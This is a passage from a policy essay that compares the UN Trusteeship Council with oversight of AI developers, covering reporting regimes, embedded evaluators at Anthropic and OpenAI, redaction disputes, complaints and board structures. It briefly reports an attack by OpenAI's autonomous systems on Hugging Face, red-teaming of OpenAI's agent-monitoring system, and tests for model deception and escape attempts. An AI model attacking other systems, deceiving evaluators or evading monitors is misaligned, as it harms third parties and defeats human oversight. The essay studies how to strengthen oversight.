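Competition may be the most important of these differences. Belgium did not risk losing Ruanda-Urundi to France by answering the questionnaire honestly. An AI company that delays a product because of an inspector's findings may lose customers to a rival, and its government may worry about falling behind another country. Ho and colleagues expect such worries to make states reluctant to regulate. The Council could examine one territory at a time, but an AI supervisor might therefore have to oversee the main competitors together.

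Unlike a trust territory, an AI model can also be copied. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run it, and there is no longer a single holder to answer for its use.

The lack of an agreement matters less for a company than for a state because a company, unlike Belgium, is subject to the laws of the countries where it operates. A national regulator could fine it or stop it from selling a product, and the Council had no such power over anyone. A body that needed AI developers' consent would probably face the kind of bargaining that let governments write most of their own trusteeship agreements. Where a state itself controls the AI system, the relationship is closer to the one between the Council and its Administering Authorities.

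### When a precedent is close enough

Researchers have had a similar argument about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. Critics say that nuclear weapons are physical objects with a narrow use, which governments controlled from the start, while AI is software with many uses that mostly comes from private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter mainly to people who want to copy a nuclear institution. Researchers also use the analogy to borrow concepts, to learn what to avoid, and to show that ambitious proposals deserve consideration.

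The Baruch Plan of 1946 has served the last two purposes. Under this American proposal, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. One work in the review concludes that countries will not accept AI rules that lock in a rival's advantage. Others cite the plan as encouraging because governments seriously discussed so large a transfer of power.

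Hatz's review may make the nuclear analogy look more useful than it is. It left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so it was less likely to include critics who only argued that the comparison was misleading. Its findings also describe how researchers use nuclear history, but not whether the lessons improved policy. Still, the distinction between copying an institution and learning from it is sound and also applies to trusteeship.

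Copying the Council would require most of the conditions in the table, but a warning from its history applies wherever AI oversight shares the cause of the original problem. Although a company is very different from a colonial government, a body that handled complaints about AI could stall waiting for the company's answer, as the Council's petitions committee did waiting for the government's. The supervised election in French Togoland would be harder to repeat, because France needed the UN's agreement to end the trust, and AI developers need nothing comparable from the UN.

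In 1946, governments considered both the trusteeship system and the Baruch Plan. They accepted trusteeship, which let them keep governing under some supervision, but not the Baruch Plan, which asked them to give up control of a technology. This suggests that supervision is easier to negotiate than international ownership, but two cases are little evidence, and the trust territories were worth far less to the great powers than nuclear weapons were.

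### The paternalism objection

Some critics would object to the comparison even if the conditions matched. The League of Nations Covenant justified mandates by describing their inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), the political theorist William Bain argues that trusteeship is paternalist by nature, because one party decides what is good for another it considers unable to decide for itself. On this view, good administration cannot make trusteeship compatible with human equality. Article 78 of the United Nations Charter gives Bain some support by excluding territories that have become UN members from trusteeship, on the grounds that relations among members rest on "sovereign equality".

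In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that the mandate system continued colonial control in a new form. International officials collected detailed information about the societies under mandate, which helped outsiders manage them, and the territories' economies still served foreign interests.

The objection to calling an AI company humanity's trustee is that it makes everyone else the company's ward. The label could make a private company's power look like a public office, and imply that the public cannot decide for itself until the company considers it ready. Governments administering trust territories used the same argument against setting dates for independence.

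The usual reply is that the methods of oversight do not depend on the colonial purpose. UN human rights committees examine governments' reports on their own countries, and some also hear complaints from individuals, without treating anyone as a ward. This answers much of Bain's objection, because reports and complaints can help check the powerful without requiring a judgment about whether other people are fit to govern themselves.

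Anghie's criticism is harder to dismiss because it also applies to the devices. In its questionnaire, the Council required governments to classify people by race and to report on the inhabitants' progress as well as the governments' own conduct. A body supervising AI companies could make a similar mistake if it collected a lot of information about users and little about the companies' decisions. The devices are worth borrowing if the questions are about the company. The word "trustee" is probably best avoided unless the people affected have some way to remove or replace whoever controls the AI.

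### Proposals to reuse the Council

In September 1991, three years before the last trusteeship ended, Guido de Marco of Malta, then president of the General Assembly, proposed a new role for the Trusteeship Council, holding in trust the environment, the climate, the resources of the sea and seabed, and the rights of future generations (De Marco, 1999, *A Renewed Trusteeship Council*). In 1996 Malta suggested that the agencies managing such areas under international conventions would be like the administrators of new trust territories, with the Council coordinating their work. This kept the original separation between the administrators and the body that supervised them.

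The UN General Assembly's *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995) only noted Malta's proposal and members' differing views. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, took up a similar idea in 1997. According to the United Nations' *A new concept of trusteeship* (1998), he wanted a high-level forum that would take a long-term view of the environment, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. It would also have connected the UN with civil society.

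In September 2005, member states instead said that the Council had "no remaining functions" and that they should delete Chapter XIII of the Charter, which created it. They said this in the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, the outcome of a world summit. De Marco had already argued against abolition, saying that removing a principal organ would upset the Charter's balance. The chapter is still there, so the Council still exists, though neither the plans to revive it nor the decision to abolish it has been carried out.

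Secretary-General António Guterres tried again in 2021, inviting states to make the Council a forum that would act on behalf of future generations and advise on global risks. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* supported him and called for a Charter amendment to make the Council a trustee for future generations. But several delegations had reservations, and the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) reports that the idea "did not find favour among Member States". Guterres then recommended a new commission under the General Assembly instead.

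In *The Opportunity in the Storm*, Damodaran (2025), a former UN official, calls AI part of the global commons and asks whether a renewed Council could be its trustee. The Council would concentrate on action rather than debate, use evidence from academic networks, and consult financial institutions about helping countries that faced hardship from taking part. No country could exempt its domestic policies from what the Council's members had agreed.

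Damodaran's proposal has some problems. The oceans and outer space lie beyond any state's territory, but AI models belong mostly to companies and run in data centres inside particular countries. The proposal would also make the Council itself the trustee, when its old job was to supervise trustees. Academic networks would summarise the evidence for the Council, so it would not have to hear from individual experts or organisations. That would save time, but hearings were one of the few ways people in the trust territories could dispute an official account.

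### What the Charter would allow

Chapter XII of the UN Charter covers only territories, so an AI model cannot become a trust territory. Article 81 allows only states or the UN itself to administer a trust territory, which rules out an AI developer as an Administering Authority.

SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons*, an earlier version of Damodaran's proposal that was about climate change, argues that Article 85 lets the Council take on a new field because it refers to "areas" instead of "territories". But the full phrase is "all areas not designated as strategic", and strategic areas are trust territories or parts of them, so "areas" almost certainly means land.

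Desai (2016), in *On the Revival of the United Nations Trusteeship Council*, suggests that the Council could start working again by amending its own rules. That would let it meet more often, and perhaps discuss AI if nobody objected. But new rules cannot give it powers that the Charter does not, or change its membership, which is now limited to the Security Council's five permanent members. Two of these, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers, and the countries with the least say in AI governance would have no seats.

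A proper new mandate would require amending the United Nations Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN has 193 members, so at least 129 must ratify, and either the United States or China could block the change by not ratifying it. A Charter review conference would not avoid this, because Article 109 has the same ratification rule.

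The UN has easier ways to work on AI than reviving the Trusteeship Council. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the Security Council and the General Assembly both heard calls for closer international scrutiny of AI. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil) argues for updating existing UN institutions because a single AI agency would have to deal with too many different problems. A revived Trusteeship Council with a general mandate for AI would have the same difficulty. The General Assembly can also create a subsidiary body without amending the Charter, and could give seats to countries that the present Council leaves out. Such a body could ask for reports and hear complaints, but would still need national governments to make companies cooperate.

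## Reports and inspections for AI developers

AI developers already fill in safety questionnaires, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them agreed to let outside inspectors work inside the company. Members of the Trusteeship Council questioned governments about their reports in open session and expected the next report to describe what the government had done about their advice. The main AI reporting schemes require neither step. Inspectors of AI companies can see more than the Council's visiting missions did, but the companies have more control over what the inspectors publish.

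### Who asks the questions

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, took effect on 1 January 2026.

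| | OECD questionnaire | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | The OECD and G7 governments, after a trial with companies | Independent experts, to fit the AI Act | The legislature sets the topics; each large developer writes its own safety framework |
| Who answers | Any developer that volunteers | Developers that sign | Developers of the most powerful models |
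| Who reads the answers | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; a state office gets summaries of risks from internal use |
| Questioning in public | None | None | None |
| Reply to earlier advice | Not required | No general duty, but updates explain what changed | Not required, but developers must justify major changes to their frameworks |
| Normal interval | A year | Six months for a developer's most capable models | Each new model; three months for internal use |

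A developer can ignore the OECD without penalty. The EU code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the duties behind it are law. The AI Act allowed the European Commission to enforce those duties with fines from August 2026. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. The state's first summary of reported safety incidents is not due until 2027.

The Council asked nearly every government the same questions, so members could compare Belgium's answers with Britain's. Under SB 53, a large developer reports against a framework it wrote itself, and a vague framework is easier to satisfy. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and question a developer, but it does so in private. A developer may answer more frankly when its competitors are not listening, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Office asked about the weak points.

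### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does the closest thing to the Council's examination of reports. It publishes reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes on its Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people inside the company used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

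*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, from August. The public version put the speed-up that AI gave to Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

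The August report contained at least one leading indicator, the kind of evidence METR had asked for in May. But no rule required Anthropic to present METR's advice beside its own response, as the Council did for governments, so outsiders have to compare the documents to find out which advice the company took.

### Inspectors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company.

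Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes.

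A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

| | UN visiting mission | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
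|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The government agreed to the dates | Anthropic volunteered | OpenAI agreed to a six-week pilot |
| Choice of inspectors | The Council chose four states and confirmed their nominees | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
| Payment | The UN paid | No fee; Anthropic gave METR free use of its models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
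| Access | A tour that local officials mostly planned | Employee-like access, internal data and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | The government could add comments but had no right to cut text | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Publication | The mission chose the date | METR publishes | Transluce publishes, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

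Embedded evaluators get more time than UN missions did. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The UN's 1958 mission had 23 days in the French Cameroons. Inspections can also uncover problems the company has missed. METR reports on its website that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

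The companies have more say over who inspects them than the Administering Authorities did. Belgium could not choose the four states that supplied a mission to Ruanda-Urundi, but OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

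Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

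Employees who want to raise a concern privately have little protection under these terms. According to NPR, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts them without OpenAI's pre-approval. UN missions had a similar weakness, since local officials received a record of what people told the missions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

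By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what the pilot covered. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. The Trusteeship Council had a similar dispute with France over the 1955 mission to Togoland, but settled the mission's instructions before it left.

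### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most informative report from these inspections so far. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

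Bot Mutiny summarises METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

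Readers can examine the benchmark figures, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't check METR's interpretation without seeing it.

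A company's formal rights over a review do not show how much of it the company will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal.

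Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report in late November. White (2026), head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. By contrast, a mission's report went to every member of the Trusteeship Council, including the Soviet Union, the administering states' harshest critic.

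### How quickly a report goes out of date

The Council examined most African reports about 13 months after the end of the year they covered. That delay would be far too long for AI. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

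At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about 12-fold in 13 months. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks at the end of the reporting year, its successors could complete twelve-hour tasks by the time the Council met. Events from the start of that year would by then be 25 months old, long enough for a 120-fold increase. The table applies the same calculation to other intervals.

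| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (California's internal-use summaries) | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months (EU updates) | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months (OECD reports) | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 13 months (the Council's African reports) | 3.6 | 12 times |
| 36 months (UN visiting missions) | 10 | 1,000 times |

The trend may not continue, and a model that handles tasks twelve times as long is not necessarily twelve times as dangerous. But a supervisor who took 13 months to recommend a safeguard would often be advising on models the company had already replaced.

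A supervisor would have to publish its conclusions within 3.6 months of the events to keep the growth in task length within one doubling. Quarterly reports, each examined within six weeks of the end of the quarter, would come close. The oldest evidence would then be four and a half months old, and task length would have grown about 2.4 times in that period.

METR's work suggests that this is feasible. Its stay at Anthropic ended on 29 October, and it published its assessment a week later. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than for each new release.

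Quarterly reports could still miss a sudden jump in ability, so a supervisor could also require a report after a serious incident or when a company starts using a much stronger model internally. Waiting for the public release would repeat the problem that Apollo Research identified.

More frequent reports also mean more paperwork, which the Council reduced by spacing out its full reports. AI developers could similarly send short quarterly updates and one full report a year.

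### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said its cuts to the METR assessment removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This argument has some force on safety as well as commercial grounds, because if AI-driven research is dangerous, a report explaining how to speed it up would add to the danger. METR (2025) found Anthropic's cuts to an earlier risk report justified on balance.

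Evaluators can also be a security risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed METR's own systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with full access to several companies would be an attractive target.

The companies also have a case for widening access in stages. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A short pilot lets both sides find problems before they commit to more. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused, so outsiders can judge whether access is growing.

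Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot test that judgment or develop better standards. METR's November assessment is a good example, because much of the evidence Anthropic removed was open to interpretation.

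Other critics doubt that the inspectors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR is better protected financially. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR could survive if Anthropic withdrew its access, but it would no longer be able to inspect the company.

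The developers are probably right that some details should stay secret, but someone other than the inspected company could decide which. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members do not run the company day to day, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure. A public body could hold the full findings under confidentiality rules, much as the EU's AI Office already receives unpublished reports from developers. It could then check the evaluator's reasoning and the company's redactions without revealing the details to competitors.

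## Complaints, membership and end dates in AI oversight

A public body that could read an AI developer's unredacted reports would still see only what the developer or its evaluators had written. Petitions gave the Trusteeship Council accounts from people affected by a government's decisions. People harmed by AI can already complain to some regulators, but people who work in the industry have the firmest promises of a reply.

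### Who can complain and who has to answer

| Route | Who can use it | Who receives it | What the sender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship petition | Anyone | The Trusteeship Council | A resolution, if the Council classed the petition as a specific grievance |
| EU AI Act complaint | Any person or organisation | A national regulator | The Act promises no reply |
| EU whistleblower report | People who learn of a breach through their work | The employer or a public authority | Feedback, normally within three months |
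| California whistleblower report | Staff who manage serious safety risks | The developer's anonymous channel | Monthly updates |
| California incident report | Developers and the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The law promises no reply |

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI products. Complainants do not need a special interest in the case, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* calls individual complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. But the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* only requires authorities to take complaints into account and follow their own procedures. The EU's data protection law goes further by requiring regulators to tell complainants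 the outcome and letting complainants go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

The right is also poorly suited to complaints about the leading developers. The Commission's AI Office, not the national regulators, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 89, only companies that build products on these models have a specific right to complain.

France and Britain stalled petitions from a banned Cameroonian party by staying silent. A developer would find it hard to stall an EU complaint that way. Market surveillance authorities can obtain documents, data sets and source code, and impose penalties. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for ignoring a request for information. But the regulator could still leave a complaint unexamined, and the person who sent it might never find out why.

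Under the Council's rules, a government lost nothing by responding late, but EU whistleblowers have better protection when a regulator fails to respond. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, normally gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower can go public and keep legal protection against retaliation.

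California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to update the whistleblower every month. Its special protections cover only employees responsible for addressing serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team might have to rely on more general laws. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports can reveal events unknown to outsiders, but they have the same weakness as an Administering Authority's annual report because the party being overseen writes them.

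An international complaints body could borrow from several of these laws. Anyone could write to it, and it would give the developer a fixed time to comment. It would then examine the complaint whether or not the developer had replied, as the UN's Committee on South West Africa did with petitions. The body could do this without the power to punish anyone, but it would need help from national regulators to obtain records that only the developer held.

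### Sorting a million messages

A body for AI complaints could receive far more messages than the Trusteeship Council did, since one person with a chatbot could send a million, each worded differently.

Suppose that 1.5 percent of a million messages contained a specific grievance, about the share that the Council accepted from the French Cameroons in 1956. Suppose also that the body used software that recognised 95 percent of these grievances and wrongly picked out 2 percent of the other messages. Staff would then have to read 14,250 real grievances and 19,700 other messages, about 34,000 in total, which is roughly the size of that 1956 batch. At ten minutes each, this would take three or four people a year.

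The software would also discard 750 real grievances. If the staff checked a random 10,000 of the discarded messages, they would probably find about eight of these. That would show roughly how often the software failed, but it would not help the other 742 people. The body would therefore need to tell senders how it had classified their messages and let them object. To stop a machine from objecting a million times, the body could require each objection to cite a specific event, such as a refused loan or a dangerous answer on a certain date.

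Rejecting every complaint written by a machine would be a mistake, because many people would use AI to write in a foreign language or to put a confused story in order. Sorting complaints by incident would be better than sorting them by author. The staff could combine all the messages about one event into a single case, as the Council's classification committee did, and list the people who said it had affected them. They should not treat the number of messages as evidence of how many people were harmed.

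The committee's worst habit was to class a whole petition as general because most of it was about politics. If a message both demanded a ban on a product and described an injury, software could instead split it, filing the demand with the general questions and sending the account of the injury to an investigator. The oversight body should not let a company's model sort complaints about that company. It could use models from two rival developers and have people read any messages the models sorted differently.

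### Who sits on the supervising boards

Unlike the Trusteeship Council, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove directors of the company it oversees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would first choose one of five directors and eventually three. By October 2026 it could choose four of seven. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust's arrangements insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

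One of the Trust's four board seats was vacant that month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie. In the Trusteeship Council a tie usually meant nothing happened, but here it would have let the person under supervision decide. Nothing suggests such a tie occurred, and the Trust's directors do not have to vote together.

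Anthropic changed the balance when it prepared to sell shares to the public. A single share now gives its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They can therefore elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust's majority then depends on a fourth, "designated" director. A board committee can refuse the Trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026). This may be why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

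The public has no vote at any stage. Existing trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic stated when it announced an earlier appointment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that a large enough majority of stockholders could also rewrite the Trust's rules. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the Trust, so any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. By contrast, an Administering Authority's agreement with the UN was public.

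The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more formal power, since it can appoint and remove every director of the OpenAI company. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. An earlier version of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Even a board with the right to remove a chief executive may therefore be unable to keep the company running if it does so.

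The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more independent of the companies and has much less power. Its 40 members serve as individual experts, like those of the League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission, and no more than two can share a nationality. It has a small element of parity, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and cannot demand information from developers. Even so, the United States opposed its appointment, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

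### A council with equal numbers of host states

Suppose the UN created an AI council with a seat for every state that hosts a leading developer and an equal number of elected seats for states that host none. Its size would depend on which developers counted as leading. If only American and Chinese companies qualified, the council would have four members. Adding Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, would bring it to eight.

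In an eight-member council, a proposal would need five votes to pass if every member voted. If the council also copied the Trusteeship Council's rule on ties, a proposal that tied twice would fail. The votes in this table are guesses about how states might act.

| Proposal | Hosts (for–against) | Non-hosts (for–against) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard questionnaire for all leading developers | 3–1 | 4–0 | Passes, 7–1 |
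| An inspection of one American company's unreleased models | 1–3 | 4–0 | Passes, 5–3 |
| The same inspection, when one non-host relies on American chips | 1–3 | 3–1 | Ties, 4–4 |
| Inspections of unreleased models in every host state | 0–4 | 4–0 | Ties, 4–4 |

Administering states had little to gain from exposing one another, but the United States and China are rivals, and each might readily vote to inspect the other's companies. The council could then find it easier to single out one country's developers than to make a rule for all of them. That country would call the decision political, with some justification, and might leave.

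Inspecting an American and a Chinese developer at the same time would reduce this problem, though both governments might then vote against the inspections. Another solution would be to require fewer votes to obtain information than to recommend action. If four votes were enough to send a developer a written question or publish a disputed finding, the hosts could not hide a subject by voting together, though they could still block a recommendation to stop training a model.

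A stricter rule would bar a host from voting on its own companies. In the third case in the table, this would turn a 4–4 tie into a 4–3 majority for the inspection. The rule would be fairer to complainants, but it would give hosts less reason to join.

That reason is mainly protection from being outvoted. In a body open to all UN members, a handful of hosts would face nearly 190 other states. With half the seats, they could join without expecting to lose every vote. They might also learn something about each other's developers, which neither Washington nor Beijing can easily do alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes a small move in this direction, American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

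Still, hosts have weaker reasons to join than the colonial powers had in 1946. Most of those powers already reported to the League of Nations on the same territories, so trusteeship extended a duty they had accepted. Hosts have no such duty for AI, and the United States voted against even a scientific panel that could not inspect anything. An equal council would probably have to begin with the questionnaire and incident reports, and might never move beyond them.

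### What would correspond to self-determination

The UN Charter offered trust territories "self-government or independence". In AI, independence might mean that countries could build and run their own advanced systems, which would reduce reliance on a few companies but spread powerful systems more widely. Self-government might mean that people could make binding rules for systems that somebody else owned, so the companies would keep their systems but lose the final say over them.

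A fixed date could force a steward to prepare for either outcome, as Somaliland's deadline forced Italy to. Anthropic gave its Trust a mild timetable, under which the Trust's share of the board grew partly with the passage of time. The Trust gained the right to choose most directors, but this moved power from stockholders to trustees and gave none to the public. Setting a date for handing over an AI system itself would be much harder. An AI developer's best model ten years from now could be unlike anything it has today, whereas Somaliland in 1960 was still recognisably the territory that Italy had agreed to give up in 1950.

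Before the people affected could vote, someone would have to decide who they were. A company's users, the citizens of its host country and the world's population might give three different answers. Someone would also have to write the question, and the Togoland votes showed how much the choice of question could matter. Anthropic's employees may vote on one director, but they don't represent the range of people the company says it serves. Regular elections for the officials who oversee developers would be more practical than a single worldwide plebiscite, and voters could correct a mistake at the next election.

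The third possibility is to transfer control once certain conditions are met. These might include a public body with enough technical staff, secure computers and a legal way for people to challenge its decisions. The trusteeship record suggests that someone other than the steward should judge whether the conditions have been met, because a steward that wants to stay can keep finding reasons to delay.

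OpenAI has proposed different conditions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the plan, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the plan does set a test for moving on, but without an independent judge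 a developer could decide for itself whether it had passed. Meeting the conditions would also let the developer go further without transferring control to anyone else.

### Amodei's proposal for outside power

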